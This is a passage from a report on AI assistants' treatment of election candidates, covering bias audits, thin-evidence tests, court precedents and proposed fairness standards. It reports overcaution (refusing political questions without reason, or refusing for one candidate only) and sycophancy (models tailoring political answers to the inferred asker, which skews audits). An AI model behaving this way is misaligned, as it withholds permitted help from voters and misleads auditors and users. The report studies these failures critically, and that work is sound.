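- covering one side and neglecting others, when several legitimate views exist and the user didn't ask for one side only;
- refusing a political question without a valid reason.

The fourth, which OpenAI calls asymmetric coverage, comes closest to an equal-time rule and was one of the three most common faults. GPT-5 scored about 30% lower for bias than earlier models, the worst of which, o3, scored 0.138. The models did well on neutral and mildly slanted questions and worse on charged ones, especially liberal ones. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity did not score zero, so a regulator could not reasonably demand a perfect score.

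OpenAI excluded web search from the test because it involves separate systems for finding and choosing sources. For questions about candidates, the test therefore omits a crucial step, which may cause much of the slant, as the study of Japan's Communist Party suggested.

OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most of those responses had nothing to do with politics, so the figure doesn't show how often election answers are biased. In the eight-week experiment on covert persuasion, Velez and colleagues classified 0.74% of 202,521 conversations as about the midterms. If election answers made up the same share of ChatGPT's responses and contained all the bias, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean that about one election answer in 74 was biased. OpenAI took its sample in 2025, well before the campaign, so this calculation only illustrates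 how much the rate depends on which responses are counted.

### Why both tests count refusals

Anthropic argues that a model that refuses to engage with some arguments fails to help people form their own judgments. OpenAI penalizes only refusals that its published rules for model behavior don't justify. Measuring refusals also serves a practical purpose, because a model that refused every political question would get top marks on a test of symmetry alone.

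Phan and colleagues score a model on whether it uses similar rhetoric about opposing subjects and, separately, on whether it gives substantive help. They designed the test this way because a model that hedges about everything does well on the first score and badly on the second. Section 315 doesn't require stations to give candidates any time, so a station that turns every candidate away complies fully.

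A uniform refusal may be unhelpful without being biased, but refusals are not always uniform. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) describes an experiment in which models had to estimate how favorably the public viewed the 2024 presidential candidates. Claude 3 Haiku refused to give an estimate for Harris but not for Trump. An audit should therefore count refusals separately for each candidate.

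### Whether any test compares candidates

The two companies' tests compare how a model treats different political viewpoints. A model could argue equally well for and against tax cuts, score highly on these tests, and still leave a challenger out of its answer about a Senate race. Anthropic's separate check on candidate questions measured only whether Claude searched the web.

Outside researchers have come closer to measuring equal treatment of candidates. Phan and colleagues included named politicians among their pairs, such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, though those two never ran against each other. In 2024, Cen and colleagues asked models which candidate various adjectives best described. Donald Trump came up most often for "divisive" and "corrupt", and Kamala Harris often for "compassionate" and "honorable". These results are hard to use as a measure of fairness because nobody has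 established how often an unbiased model would choose each candidate for each adjective.

The Princeton team asked about real opponents, including where Ohio's Senate candidates stood on corporate corruption. The Algorithms+Elections Project recorded each answer's length, its sources, which candidate it named first and its tone about each one, which are most of the features a rule would need. So far, though, the team has mainly reported how memory changed the answers rather than whether the candidates received equal treatment.

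Inclusion is the easiest feature to check because an official answer exists, so failures can be identified without a theory of fairness. For The Washington Post's *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) had six chatbots produce more than 3,000 guides for addresses in every US county. ChatGPT listed a Senate race in Missouri that was not on the ballot, and Claude put local politicians from Wyoming into federal races. The chatbots failed to give the address's congressional district 48% of the time, and a voter needs the district to get the right list of House candidates.

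Researchers use AI judges to measure tone and depth, and the results depend heavily on the choice of judge and rubric. Phan and colleagues' judge looked for 38 rhetorical techniques. On consistency of rhetoric, GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 40.5%, and the best of the leading models scored 47.4%. These scores are averages of three-point ratings, so they don't mean that most answers were biased. A regulator who set the pass mark at 90% would have passed four of the six models in Anthropic's test and none of the leading models in Phan and colleagues' test. Anthropic warned that a test with more dimensions will pass fewer models.

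Anthropic's grader agreed with GPT-5 on 92% of pairs, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed only 85% of the time. That consistency is useful, but the two models could make the same mistakes. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compares the average score of two AI judges with a human coder's score. The two scores matched exactly on 28% of answers, partly because an average can fall between whole numbers, and came within one point on 78%. That level of agreement is high enough to spot a trend across thousands of answers but too low to settle one candidate's complaint.

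### Polistemics and the problem of thin evidence

The West Virginia exchange depended on how an assistant behaves when it has little information. *Polistemics* (Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues, 2026) tested this with the 2025 national elections in Germany and the Netherlands. It used parties' official answers to the Wahl-O-Mat and StemWijzer, two popular questionnaires that match voters with parties. For each question, a model received a party's name, a policy statement and a passage explaining the party's position, and had to describe that position.

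The researchers then removed the passage, made it vague, added a contradictory one, surrounded it with irrelevant text or replaced it with an opposing party's position. Three smaller AI models judged whether each answer was faithful to the evidence, free of slant and suitably confident.

With clear evidence, the models averaged 97%, and scores for individual German parties ranged only from 94% to 99%. The models did almost as well with irrelevant or replaced text. The average fell to 86% when the evidence was missing, 85% when it was vague and 80% when it was contradictory. Models often presented a vague passage as a definite position, or picked one of two conflicting statements without mentioning the conflict.

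When the passage was missing, GPT-5.4 always declined to state a position, much as ChatGPT did with Fetty Anderson. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash usually said they had no evidence but often answered anyway from their training data. Those answers matched the party's position 93% of the time for Claude and 79% for Qwen. A voter might prefer a guess as accurate as Claude's to no answer, though the test covered established national parties. Training data contains much less about a first-time candidate, whose positions may also differ from the party's.

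The errors were unevenly distributed among the parties. When evidence was missing, Qwen scored 28 points lower for the German left-wing party Die Linke than for the others, mainly because it answered from memory more often. All three models also softened the parties' language, especially that of Die Linke and the far-right AfD. Replacing the parties' names with labels such as "Party A" reduced this softening in GPT-5.4's answers, so the names themselves seem to have affected the wording.

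The overall scores are the least useful results for a regulator. All three models scored between 86% and 92% on the German election, and a rule based on that average would have missed the gap for Die Linke. An auditor should test how models answer when there is little or conflicting material about a candidate, as is usually the case for challengers, and report the results for each candidate. Swapping or hiding candidates' names is also a good way to check whether a model treats the same record differently depending on whose it is.

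The study is a limited template because it covers parties rather than candidates, and it tests one party at a time without asking the models to compare them. Peters and colleagues did not check their AI judges against people, and a trivial unsupported detail could count as much as an invented policy. They could also check answers against the positions that German and Dutch parties write down on the same list of questions before each election. American auditors mostly lack a comparable record.

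### When the model adjusts to the auditor

An auditor also has to decide who appears to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) tested six models on three standard sets of political questions in April 2026. When they had no information about the asker, all six models leaned left. On the 500 survey questions that most divided the parties, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70% to 77% of the time.

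The researchers then added one sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. The share fell to between 14% and 43%. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, it rose only to between 85% and 93%. On the researchers' main measure, the shift to the right was about eight times as large as the shift to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel think the models had already assumed a left-leaning asker. When they asked models to describe the person behind the questions, 94% of the replies named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer that person wanted to hear, the models chose the Democrats' preferred answer 75% of the time. A model's account of its own reasoning is weak evidence, and the models may also have had little room to move further left. Whatever the explanation, one sentence about the asker reversed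 the apparent politics of all six models on those 500 questions.

A regulator who sent every assistant the same plain questions would therefore measure only how each one answers people who sound like regulators. The results could be misleading, because an assistant might look left-leaning in the audit but give conservative users conservative answers, or look neutral on average but agree with everyone. The obvious remedy is to repeat the questions with askers of different politics and publish the full range of results.

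Even that leaves no neutral starting point. The researchers described the asker as a student doing civics homework, an "ordinary American" or a retiree. The student got nearly the same answers as an asker with no description, while the other two got answers slightly further to the right. The study asked for the models' views on issues, not for facts about candidates, so real voters' questions may produce even smaller shifts. Still, a company disputing an audit could argue that the auditor had picked the wrong voter.

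### What a candidate audit would need

A useful audit would start from real questions from voters, including vague ones ("who should I vote for?") and ones that set a standard, such as Chris Johnson's request for the most libertarian candidate in Georgia. It would include follow-ups, because assistants often refuse at first and then answer when pressed. Anthropic's paired prompts test only one reply at a time. The auditor would also have to use the consumer products with web search on, since voters see those.

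An auditor would need to test each question with many wordings and several kinds of asker. Cen and colleagues varied both in their 2024 study. Hagar's approach would add a second stage that keeps the search results fixed, so the auditor could tell whether a slant came from the search or the model.

An auditor would have to run each prompt many times because the same prompt can produce different answers. If an assistant names the incumbent first 60% of the time, the auditor would need about 200 answers to distinguish that reliably from an even split, so a campaign's screenshot of one bad answer proves very little. Testing would also have to continue throughout the campaign, since models and web pages change.

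Measuring equal treatment is feasible for major races. Twenty questions in ten wordings, from four kinds of asker, with ten runs each, would produce 8,000 answers per race. The 35 Senate seats and 36 governorships contested in 2026 would require 568,000 answers per assistant, less than half the average number per model that Cen's team collected in 2024. An auditor could only sample the many thousands of local contests.

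The baseline is the hardest part to agree on. The official ballot can determine which candidates an answer includes. Order can be judged by whether each candidate is listed first equally often over many answers, at least when the voter has expressed no preference. Descriptions of candidates' positions could be compared with statements the candidates file themselves, checked against their votes if they have held office. However, no national collection of such statements exists for American races.

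A candidate whom an assistant left off the list could prove it with the ballot, but tone and criticism have no comparable reference. Andrew Hall and two coauthors, whose work the Stanford Graduate School of Business describes, use people's perceptions of slant, while Anthropic and OpenAI use rubrics they wrote. A candidate who objected to the tone of an answer would therefore first have to persuade the regulator to adopt a particular definition of bias.

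## Whether a government could impose such a rule on AI companies

The First Amendment restrains governments, so an AI company is free to give every candidate the same number of words. A constitutional question arises only if Congress, a state or an agency orders companies to treat candidates equally. The Supreme Court has considered similar orders to radio stations, newspapers and social media platforms, with different results. It has never ruled on AI assistants, so much depends on which of the three an assistant most resembles.

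### Radio stations and *Red Lion*

On November 27, 1964, the Pennsylvania radio station WGCB broadcast a 15-minute program by the conservative preacher Billy James Hargis. Hargis attacked Fred Cook, who had written a hostile book about Barry Goldwater. He said that a newspaper had fired Cook for making false charges against city officials and that Cook had then worked for a Communist-affiliated publication. Cook asked for free time to reply, and the station refused. The FCC ordered the station to give him the time whether or not he would pay.

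In *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969), the Supreme Court ruled against the broadcaster and also upheld the FCC's rules on personal attacks and political editorials. Justice Byron White noted that before 1927, anyone could transmit, and stations drowned one another out. There were too few frequencies for everyone, so the government had to choose who could broadcast. White reasoned that a station licensed to use this scarce resource had no constitutional right to keep other views off it, because the public's right to hear those views took priority over the station's right to choose what to air.

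The broadcasters warned that stations would avoid controversial subjects. The Court called that danger speculative and said the FCC could guard against it. Sixteen years later, the FCC concluded that the danger was real.

The Free Speech Center's *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Communications Commission* notes that the Court did not explicitly uphold the whole fairness doctrine in that case, although people reasonably assumed it had.

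### Newspapers and *Tornillo*

Pat Tornillo, who led a teachers' organization in Miami, ran for the Florida House of Representatives in 1972. The *Miami Herald* published two editorials against him, one of which mentioned an illegal teachers' strike he had led. He demanded that the paper print his replies word for word, and it declined.

A 1913 Florida statute let a candidate demand free space to reply when a newspaper attacked the candidate's character or record. The reply could be as long as the attack, and the newspaper had to print it in an equally conspicuous place and in the same kind of type. Refusing to print it was a crime.

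*Miami Herald Publishing Co. v. Tornillo* (1974) is the closest American precedent for an equal-time rule on written descriptions of candidates. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down a law that required newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticized, and it gave three main reasons. First, forcing a paper to publish something is as much a government command as forbidding it to publish. Second, a compulsory reply penalizes the paper for its original article by adding costs and taking up space. Third, even if the reply cost nothing, the law would intrude on editors' decisions about what to print and how to treat public issues and officials.

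The third reason matters most for AI. Adding a paragraph about a rival candidate costs an AI company almost nothing, so the company could not object much to the expense, but it could still object to the government deciding what its assistant's answer must include.

The opinion in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* does not mention *Red Lion*, decided only five years earlier. Justice White, who wrote *Red Lion*, agreed that Florida could not make a newspaper print a candidate's reply, even though the FCC could make a station broadcast one.

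### Social media feeds and *Moody*

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws to stop large social media platforms from suppressing political content. Texas barred platforms from discriminating by viewpoint. Florida barred them from banning candidates or using algorithms to promote or bury posts by or about candidates. Two trade groups, NetChoice and CCIA, sued.

The Supreme Court sent both cases back in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a platform engages in its own expression when it selects and arranges other people's posts, and that Texas could not interfere with those choices "simply because it would prefer a different mix of messages". Justice Samuel Alito and two colleagues considered that part of the opinion nonbinding.

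Lower courts have begun to apply it. Techdirt's *Judge Says Florida’s Social Media Law Is “Literally Impossible” To Obey* (2026) describes a June ruling by Judge Robert Hinkle. Florida argued that algorithms, not people, decide what users see. Hinkle replied that people write the standards, build the algorithms that apply them, and keep a great deal of content off the platforms, so curation that is partly automated still receives First Amendment protection. But he refused to decide the case for either side without a trial.

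The *Moody* majority did not rule on feeds whose algorithms respond only to users' behavior and apply no content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett questioned whether a company makes an expressive choice if it leaves the decision to an AI tool.

In August 2026, a federal court in San Jose refused to block a California law on personalized feeds. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which is hostile to the ruling, summarizes it as protecting a platform's decision to block speech but not its decision to recommend it. If higher courts adopt that distinction, AI companies will find it harder to defend the parts of an answer that are based on information about the user.

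### Whether a model's answer is speech

All of this assumes that an assistant's output counts as speech. The best-known ruling on that question came in a lawsuit by Megan Garcia, who alleged that a chatbot made by Character Technologies caused her 14-year-old son's suicide. The company asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds.

In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway refused, writing that the company had failed to explain "why words strung together by an LLM are speech", according to Courthouse News. She was "not prepared" to call the output speech "at this stage", the Free Speech Center reported, but she allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive it. Courthouse News overstated the ruling when it reported that she had found such models are not speech.

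Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page by the civil liberties group FIRE, calls the judge's First Amendment analysis "cursory". AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that the decision "misses the mark". The parties later settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

Other courts may soon have to answer the question. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that the widow of a man who died in a shooting at Florida State University has told a federal court that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defense. She alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. As of July 2026, courts had given no definitive guidance, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?*.

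That article sets out the case against protection, which is that a language model's output is not speech because the model strings words together according to probability, without meaning to communicate anything. Corbin Barthold of NetChoice answered this kind of argument at the September panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy. He argued that people use language models for speech, just as they use video cameras, even though neither is a person. He added that Americans have a right to read Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights himself.

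Barthold also described developers' choices as expressive, including how strongly a model disagrees with a user who seems to be wrong. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took the middle position that some of what developers do is expressive but a lot is not. Her view is probably the better guide to how courts will proceed. A judge could decide that a chatbot's role-play with a child deserves little protection and still protect a company's policy on describing Senate candidates.

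An equal-time law would be hard to defend even if courts decided that a model's answers are not the company's speech. The government would still be prescribing part of the answer when a voter asked about a race, and the voter's right to receive political information without government interference doesn't depend on who or what wrote it.

Supporters of a rule can also appeal to listeners' rights. In *Red Lion*, the U.S. Supreme Court relied on the public's right to hear to justify regulating stations, and an equal-time law would give voters more information about more candidates. But the Florida Supreme Court upheld the newspaper law on the same ground, that a right of reply increased the flow of information to the public, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision.

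### Which precedent fits

An AI assistant has little in common with the station in *Red Lion*. Companies don't need a license to run an assistant, and ChatGPT's answers don't interfere with Gemini's. The precedent is weak even for broadcasters. Lyons doubts that the Supreme Court would uphold *Red Lion* today, and the FCC rejected the scarcity argument in 1987.

An AI assistant is closer to a newspaper, because it composes its own account of the candidates. In this respect an AI company has a better claim than the platforms in *Moody*. Users know that other people wrote the posts in a feed, but a sentence the law forced into an assistant's answer would look as if the company had chosen it.

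An AI company's First Amendment claim is weaker than a newspaper's in another respect. An editor at the *Herald* approved the editorials about Tornillo before the paper printed them, but nobody at OpenAI reads an answer about a county judge before the voter does. The company's written policies partly make up for this. Judge Hinkle relied on the platforms' published standards, and AI companies can cite similar documents. Anthropic trains Claude to treat opposing viewpoints with equal depth, and OpenAI has published rules on objectivity. A company that adopts its own fairness standard therefore has a better argument against a government that tries to impose a different one.

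ChatGPT's memory is a harder case. The Princeton study found that memory tilted answers slightly toward the user's party, and no OpenAI policy calls for that tilt. The tilt resembles the automatic tailoring that the Supreme Court left undecided in *Moody*. A law requiring companies to let users turn memory off for election questions would probably fare better in court than one dictating how answers describe candidates.

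A law that singles out answers about candidates regulates speech based on its content, so courts would normally apply strict scrutiny. The government would have to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. It could probably show a compelling interest in fair elections, but it would have a much harder time showing that the restriction is necessary. Velez and colleagues found that eight weeks of covert steering barely moved opinion, and a company could point to milder measures such as publishing audits or correcting errors.

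A recent dispute over AI images shows how a law's drafting can affect whether it survives a free-speech challenge. In 2020, Minnesota's highest court upheld a law against sharing intimate images, partly because it required intent and lack of consent and exempted protected uses such as journalism. Techdirt's *Judge* (2026) argues that a newer Minnesota law on AI tools that "nudify" people omits nearly all these limits. When xAI challenged the newer law, a federal judge declined to suspend it because the company had waited almost three months to sue. The judge did not rule on the free-speech argument. An equal-time law could likewise remain in force through an election even if a court later struck it down.

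### Could a few companies replace a few frequencies?

The best argument for treating AI companies like broadcasters is that leading AI models are now scarce, as broadcast frequencies used to be. They cost so much to build that only a few companies can make them. Phones, browsers and search engines come with one assistant preinstalled, and many people will use whichever one they see first. Rivals can't see or reply to the answers it gives in private, so the public loses the open debate that the First Amendment is supposed to protect. On this view, *Red Lion* still applies because the decision rested on the public's need to hear competing views, and the Court warned against private monopolies over ideas.

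Tornillo's lawyers made much the same argument about newspapers, with better evidence. Groups and chains owned nearly half of American dailies, and a report before the Court found effective competition in only 4% of large cities. The owner of a town's only newspaper might also own a local television station and a radio station. Starting a rival paper had become almost impossible. The Supreme Court spent several pages on this trend and still struck down the law. An AI company could argue that its users have more choices than most newspaper readers did in 1974.

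Supporters have a better precedent in cable television. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC*, which reached the Supreme Court twice in the 1990s, cable operators challenged the "must carry" rules that required them to transmit local stations. The Court refused to apply *Red Lion*'s scarcity argument to cable. But because the rules did not depend on what the stations broadcast, it used a less demanding test than strict scrutiny and eventually upheld the rules 5–4. An operator owned the wire into the home, so it could cut subscribers off from any channel it left out.

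The justices contrasted this with newspapers. Even a monopoly paper can't stop its readers from getting another publication. An AI company is in the same position as long as voters can open a competitor's product. If a phone maker blocked every assistant but its own, it would have something like a cable operator's power, but the natural remedy would be to require it to allow other assistants, which would not regulate how many words any of them gives a candidate.

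Justice Clarence Thomas suggested another route in 2021, when he wrote that lawmakers might treat dominant digital platforms as common carriers, which must serve all customers alike, as telephone companies do. The analogy fits a service that carries other people's messages much better than it fits an assistant that writes its own.

In 1974 the Court did not have to consider answers given in private. Tornillo could read the editorials about him and call a press conference, whereas a candidate may never find out how an assistant described him. This difference is the strongest part of the new argument, but it supports making the answers visible more than it supports controlling them.

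Some versions of an equal-treatment rule would be more likely to survive in court than others. A duty to give each candidate equal words would conflict with *Tornillo*, and so would a right to have the candidate's own statement inside the answer. Putting the statement in a clearly labeled box beside the answer would at least avoid presenting it as the company's own speech. A duty to link to the official list of candidates is the safest version, because courts are more tolerant of laws that make businesses disclose plain, uncontroversial facts. Companies could still argue that the lenient test for such laws was meant for commercial advertising, not political information.

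### What the government may demand as a customer

The government has more freedom when it buys an AI model than when it regulates one. President Trump used that freedom on July 23, 2025, when he signed an executive order on what he called "woke" AI. Its text, the Federal Register's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), lets agencies buy only language models that meet two principles:

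- **Truth-seeking.** The model should answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty when reliable information is incomplete or contradictory.
- **Ideological neutrality.** Developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order contains nothing about elections or candidates. It also states that the government "should be hesitant to regulate the functionality of AI models" that private customers use.

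The White House budget office turned the order into instructions that December. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, told agencies to put the two principles into every new contract for a language model and to update their buying policies by March 11, 2026. Sellers must provide at least a usage policy, a summary of the model, guides for users, and a way to report biased answers. Agencies can also ask for the system prompt or the results of bias tests, including tests with paired political prompts, the method Anthropic uses. If a seller refuses to fix a violation, the agency can end the contract. The instructions expire after two years unless the budget office extends them.

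Agencies have been carrying this out. In May the Department of Energy (2026) issued guidance on the principles for its own contracts. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, proposed a standard contract clause in March and revised it in June after companies objected. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the revision keeps the principles but drops an explicit reference to diversity, equity and inclusion. It also requires the government to give a seller written notice and a chance to fix the problem before charging it for replacing the model.

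In *Evaluating the “Woke AI” Executive Order*, Rozenshtein (2025) concludes that the order is probably constitutional. He relies on *Rust v. Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court let the government fund family planning services while refusing to pay for discussion of abortion. The government may likewise specify the kind of AI it buys, but it may not use a contract to control what the seller does elsewhere. In 2013 the Court ruled that the government could not require groups fighting HIV to adopt a policy against prostitution as a condition of funding. A county also may not cancel a trash hauler's contract because the hauler criticized its officials.

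The best counterargument Rozenshtein considers is that the line between the two kinds of control may not exist in practice. If a developer can't afford one model for the government and another for the public, the contract terms will change the answers everyone gets. He thinks two features of the order weaken this objection. The order targets judgments that developers add intentionally, mostly in later stages of training, where separate versions are more feasible. A seller can also satisfy the neutrality principle by disclosing documents such as its system prompt, which Anthropic and xAI already publish.

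An AI company could therefore sell a model to the government and still favor one candidate in its public assistant. The order can encourage companies to test for political bias, but it gives voters and candidates no right to a balanced answer.

### Pressure without a rule

Sen. Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, released letters to AI companies on the day Trump signed the order, urging them to fight it. He warned that companies with federal contracts worth millions or billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to avoid answers that upset the administration. He called neutrality "vague" and accused Republicans of objecting only to bias against their own side. As evidence, he cited their failure to investigate Grok's statement in May 2025 that xAI had tried to train it to appeal to the right, though a chatbot's account of its own training does not reliably show what its developer did.

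Markey's claim that the order was "patently unconstitutional" is also too strong, given *Rust* and the easy option of disclosure, though he made it before the details were clear. His point about incentives is stronger, because a company may change its public product to please a large customer even if the contract doesn't require it. Trump made his wishes plain at the signing, when he encouraged "all American companies" to reject "poisonous Marxism" in their technology, according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

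In letters from Missouri earlier that month, Andrew Bailey went beyond encouragement and threatened a consumer-deception claim over how chatbots had ranked recent presidents. Consumer law lets states punish false claims about a product, but a ranking of presidents is a political opinion, which the First Amendment protects even if many people find it unfair. Officials may criticize such an answer, but the Supreme Court held unanimously in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not threaten enforcement to suppress speech they dislike.

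Bailey's theory is plausible in one case. If a company advertises its assistant as neutral but secretly instructs it to favor a candidate, it has misled its customers about the product. A voluntary promise of fairness could then become partly enforceable. Investigators could prove a secret instruction fairly easily once they had the system prompt. It would be far harder to prove that an answer was unbalanced without asking a court to decide what a balanced one looks like, and companies might respond to that risk by promising less.

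### Rules in Brazil and Europe

Other countries give regulators more power. Brazil's Superior Electoral Court runs elections and writes binding rules for them. For the 2024 municipal elections, it required campaigns to label material created with AI, banned deepfakes, and barred campaigns from using chatbots to simulate conversations with a candidate. These rules covered campaigns' use of AI, not how a company's assistant describes candidates.

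The European Union's Digital Services Act comes closer. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks they pose to elections, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide revenue. The duty applies to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU once the European Commission has designated them. The Commission designated Google Search and Microsoft's Bing in 2023, so the duty extends to AI summaries in their results. In March 2024 it asked both companies how they were handling the risks of generative AI, including false information about voting.

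The law applies less clearly to a standalone assistant. The act covers platforms that spread users' posts to the public, which a private chat does not do. It also covers search engines, which an assistant resembles when it looks things up on the web. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, so the feature has enough users to be designated under the act.

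The EU's AI Act also lists election systems as high-risk, but only if they are intended to influence how people vote. That would cover a chatbot built to win votes for a party. A general assistant that answers a question about the candidates probably isn't covered, unless its maker intends it to sway voters. Peters and colleagues, who cite both laws, point out that no standard audit exists for the assessments these laws require.

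Neither European law gives a candidate a right to as many words as an opponent gets. Under the Digital Services Act, a company identifies the risks of its own service and chooses how to reduce them, and the European Commission can then judge whether it has done enough. A company could adopt a rule of equal treatment to reduce those risks, but the rule would no longer be entirely voluntary, since dropping it before an election might lead to an investigation.

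## Other standards that have been proposed

Equal shares are easy to count, but they work badly in crowded races or when one candidate has a much longer record than another. Regulators and researchers have proposed or tried at least six other standards, some of which European voters already know from voting aids and election broadcasts.

None of the proposed standards would make an assistant fully neutral, and Fisher and colleagues argue that nothing could. A moderate answer, halfway between left and right, still takes a political position, and silence helps whichever side is already stronger. People also disagree about what neutrality looks like, so an answer that satisfies one voter can seem slanted to another. But Fisher and colleagues draw on the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A developer can approximate it in several ways, each with a drawback.

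### Decline and refer

The simplest standard is to write nothing about the candidates and send the voter to an official or nonpartisan source. Most companies did something like this in 2024. A milder version lets the assistant answer questions about candidates but not recommend one.

The best-known case for declining to give voting advice comes from the Dutch data protection authority, which warned voters a week before the general election of October 29, 2025, not to ask chatbots which party to choose. It had tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French assistant Le Chat. Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien (2025) report in *Fact check* that the authority gave the chatbots 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament and asked for voting advice.

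The authority built the profiles from statements in two established online voting aids, StemWijzer and Kieskompas, then checked whether the chatbots picked the party each profile represented. Its press release, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *AP warns* (2025), reports that the top choice was either the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in more than 56% of cases, and in above 80% for one chatbot. Fifteen parties had won seats at the previous election, so accurate matching would have put those two first only about 13% of the time.

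The chatbots almost never suggested the Christian Democrats or the farmers' party BBB, even when a profile matched one of them exactly. The Christian Democrats went on to win 18 of the 150 seats. *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026), a later report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, describes a "vacuum cleaner effect", in which the chatbots recommended one big party on each side for profiles that matched its smaller neighbors. Party size doesn't fully explain the recommendations, because the chatbots also suggested JA21, a young right-wing party with less press coverage, surprisingly often.

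Danish researchers found a similar imbalance in early 2026. They invented voters from real candidates' questionnaire answers and asked several models which party each voter should support. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the models recommended three parties far too often: the Red–Green Alliance on the left, the Moderates in the center and Liberal Alliance on the right. Some models never put the Conservatives or Venstre first, though both are long-established.

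The Dutch chatbots often picked the wrong party from the correct side of the political spectrum. That is a serious fault in a parliament of 15 parties, but it matters less in an American general election with two main candidates. The Dutch evidence applies better to American primaries, where voters choose among several candidates with similar views.

Monique Verdier, the authority's vice president, urged companies to prevent people from using their chatbots for voting advice. Joost van der Burgt, who managed the project, wanted chatbots to refuse these requests as plainly as they refuse to explain how to make an improvised weapon. The comparison is a stretch, since every voter has to choose somehow, and a voter the assistant turns away may guess.

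Refusals also fail in practice. The authority's 2026 report notes that the measures companies had promised against voting advice often didn't work. American voters have often got past refusals too.

When an assistant refers voters elsewhere instead of discussing candidates, the usefulness of the referral depends on the source. A Dutch voter can use StemWijzer or Kieskompas to see where each party stands. An American election office can provide the names on the ballot and the polling hours, but often nothing about what the candidates would do in office. The assistant's silence also hurts newcomers more than famous candidates.

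The milder version answers some of these objections. Jianlong Zhu, a researcher at Saarland University, told Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien that users should ask "about parties as opposed to receiving recommendations". The Dutch authority also accepts that chatbots can make election information more accessible. But informing can easily become recommending, because a list of facts chosen to suit a voter's stated values can point to one candidate as clearly as a recommendation.

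The Dutch government has not turned the warning into a rule. In answers to parliament in March, the interior minister, Heerma (2026), wrote that national law gave too little basis for regulating general chatbots as voting aids. He was instead talking to the companies and the European Commission.

### Answer from a curated record

An assistant could instead answer questions about candidates only from an agreed record. An independent organization would send everyone on the ballot the same questions and publish their replies. The assistant would quote or summarize the replies, attribute each position to the candidate, and tell the voter when a candidate didn't reply.

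This alternative is the closest of the six to the equal opportunities rule. Every candidate gets the same invitation and can answer in their own words, however little press coverage they have had. It is also more generous than Section 315 in that candidates wouldn't have to file a request within a week or wait for a rival to appear.

Before Germany's federal election of February 2025, Michel Schimpf and a team of researchers launched Wahl.Chat, a chatbot that answers questions about political parties, such as where a party stands on climate change. It relies on party manifestos and tells the user when a manifesto doesn't cover a subject. The team instructed it to present a position as the party's claim and not as a fact. Users can also have it check a claim against the web.

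Naomi Kamoen of Tilburg University has helped develop a more tightly controlled Dutch chatbot. It explains the statements and difficult terms in a voting aid, and researchers write its answers in advance. That almost rules out invented positions, but the chatbot can only answer questions its makers expected.

In the Dutch municipal elections of March 2026, amateur voting aids built on language models lacked a reliable record and gave false information in Gouda, Leiden and De Ronde Venen. One recommended parties that weren't running. Heerma wrote that such tools remain unreliable even under very strict instructions, because the models don't draw on expert-checked election information or local party programs. One of the aids, keus.nl, ran on Claude, and its maker took it offline. A list of the parties on each ballot would have prevented the worst of these errors.

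On March 12, the data protection authority warned that national chatbots ignored local parties, according to NL Times' *voting aid* page.

There is less evidence on how well a curated record works. Nobody appears to have compared voters who used Wahl.Chat with voters who used an ordinary assistant. A record would probably help most if its questions required specific answers, since the models in the Polistemics tests did worse with vague statements.

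The main objection is that candidates describe themselves favorably. A manifesto leaves out unpopular plans and broken promises. A senator's own statement may not mention a vote that her opponent would emphasize. If the assistant relied only on such statements, it would treat both candidates alike by ignoring the best evidence about one of them.

Supporters can reply that the record could include official voting histories, labeled separately from the candidates' statements. That is sensible, but it brings back the imbalance between incumbents and newcomers. The assistant could at least show why one entry was longer. It could also put a correction beside a false claim.

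Cost is a bigger obstacle in the United States. A German party has one national manifesto, while a Los Angeles ballot can include dozens of local contests. Some states, including Washington and Oregon, already publish candidates' statements in voters' pamphlets, which an assistant could use, but elsewhere someone would have to collect the statements.

Whoever chose the questions would gain some power. The Dutch government has so far stayed out of voting aids because it believes the state should be neutral in election debates. An AI company would be even less suitable if it was also spending money on the race. A nonprofit with a published method would be a better choice, especially if every candidate could see the questions and object to them in advance.

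### Match candidates to the voter's criteria

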